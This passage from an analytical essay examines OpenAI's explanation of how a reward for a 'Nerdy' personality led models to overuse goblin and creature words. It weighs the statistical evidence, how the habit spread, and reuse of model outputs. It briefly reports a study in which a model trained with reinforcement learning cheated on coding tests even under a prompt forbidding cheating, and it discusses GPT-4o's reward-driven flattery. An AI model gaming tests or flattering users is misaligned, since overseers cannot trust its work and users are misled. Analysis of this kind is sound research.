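Comparing outputs for the same task rules out that creature words just appeared in easier tasks. The result is also unlikely to be chance. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 positive, and 21 coin flips would give 16 or more heads only about 1% of the time. OpenAI already suspected the training for personalities, so this signal wasn't an arbitrary pick. That matters because, among 20 reward signals, at least one would reach that level by chance in nearly a quarter of audits. A more serious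 gap is that OpenAI reports how often the difference was positive but not its size, which determines how far training would push the habit.

The comparison also can't show that the reward favoured the creatures themselves. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and this reward was meant to encourage playfulness. OpenAI later identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tic words too, so the reward may have favoured whimsical metaphors more broadly. Replacing "a little goblin" with "a little problem" in the same outputs and rescoring them would help distinguish a preference for creatures from a preference for playfulness, but OpenAI doesn't report such a test.

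OpenAI's account also doesn't explain why the reward favoured creature words, or specify whether the reward was a model trained on human comparisons or a judge model following instructions. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's guess that a couple of raters must have loved goblin imagery, and ends by declaring him right. OpenAI's account supports him only on the role of the reward and doesn't mention raters. A judge model told to look for playful language could have produced the same preference without any raters.

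### Spread beyond the personality

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to outputs written with the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions of goblins also became more common without the prompt. The company tracked these mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same percentage with and without it. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the personality training to the rest of the model.

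Transfer is plausible, since the same weights produce both kinds of answer. But we would also expect parallel increases if some other part of training favoured creature words everywhere. A training run without the Nerdy reward would distinguish these explanations, but OpenAI doesn't report one.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested how far a goblin habit spreads in small open models, using supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. They trained the models on answers that mentioned goblins, always with the same system prompt, and then tested them with other prompts. The table shows how often the answers mentioned goblins, averaged over three training prompts.

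| Earlier training on goblin answers without a system prompt | With the training prompt | With other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Yes | 72.8% | 68.0% |

A habit learned under a distinctive prompt can therefore appear almost only under that prompt, unless the model already has the habit by default. But a different behaviour, learned through reinforcement learning, did spread to other prompts. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model to write code under one prompt, it learned to cheat on the tests in 50% of its answers. It also cheated in 42% to 55% of answers under three other prompts, one of which forbade cheating. OpenAI's explanation is thus possible, but a habit learned under one prompt doesn't always spread to others.

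### Reusing model outputs

OpenAI also describes a second route, through supervised fine-tuning. A reward makes a model mention goblins more often in the outputs it writes during training. Developers then reuse some of those outputs as demonstrations, and a model trained on them learns to mention goblins too, including in conversations where the original reward never applied.

This reuse could amplify a trait from one model to the next. Suppose the reward multiplies the odds of a creature word by 5 in each round, and the next model starts at the resulting rate. A word that begins in 0.1% of answers would appear in 0.5% after one round, 2.4% after two and 11% after three. In practice, the next model would start at a lower rate because its demonstrations come from many sources.

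OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It gives no count and doesn't compare the words' frequency with that in ordinary text, so it is hard to judge how much these examples contributed.

When a trait spreads this way, a search for documents finds the demonstrations from which the new model learned the habit. But those demonstrations contain the habit because of the reward that trained an earlier model, so the search has to continue back to that reward.

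GPT-5.5 gives the best evidence that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with that model, but mentions rose again compared with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5's training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI doesn't say whether that training still included the Nerdy reward, so the increase could have come from the reward, the reused outputs or both.

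OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. This confirms that the prompt affected mentions when the model was in use, but it doesn't test the reward's effect, because removing a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out data containing creature words. It reports no results from this, and because it made both changes together, a fall in mentions wouldn't show which one was responsible.

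As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were relevant. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) suggests the company published its explanation because so many people had noticed the instruction.

### A balance of terms and a single term

The GPT-4o explanation involves the balance between several reward terms, while the goblin explanation involves only one term. A single-term explanation is easier to support from training logs, because one can compare the term's scores for outputs with and without the trait. Supporting an explanation based on balance also requires knowing each term's weight and the size of its reward gap between those outputs.

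| Inference | GPT-4o flattery | Creature words |
|---|---|---|
| The trait increased | Strong | Strong, though absolute rates are missing |
| The suspected reward favoured it | Plausible, with no published measurement | Good, from outputs for the same task |
| The reward caused the increase | Plausible, but several changes coincided | Good with the Nerdy prompt, weaker without it |
| The source of the reward's preference | Plausibly users' votes | Unknown |

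Neither account includes a controlled retraining, which would be a stronger test. For the goblins, four small training runs could give a first answer, one for each combination of including or omitting the Nerdy reward and the reused outputs. For GPT-4o, OpenAI could start without any training by using the primary reward and the vote reward separately to score flattering and frank answers to the same prompts.
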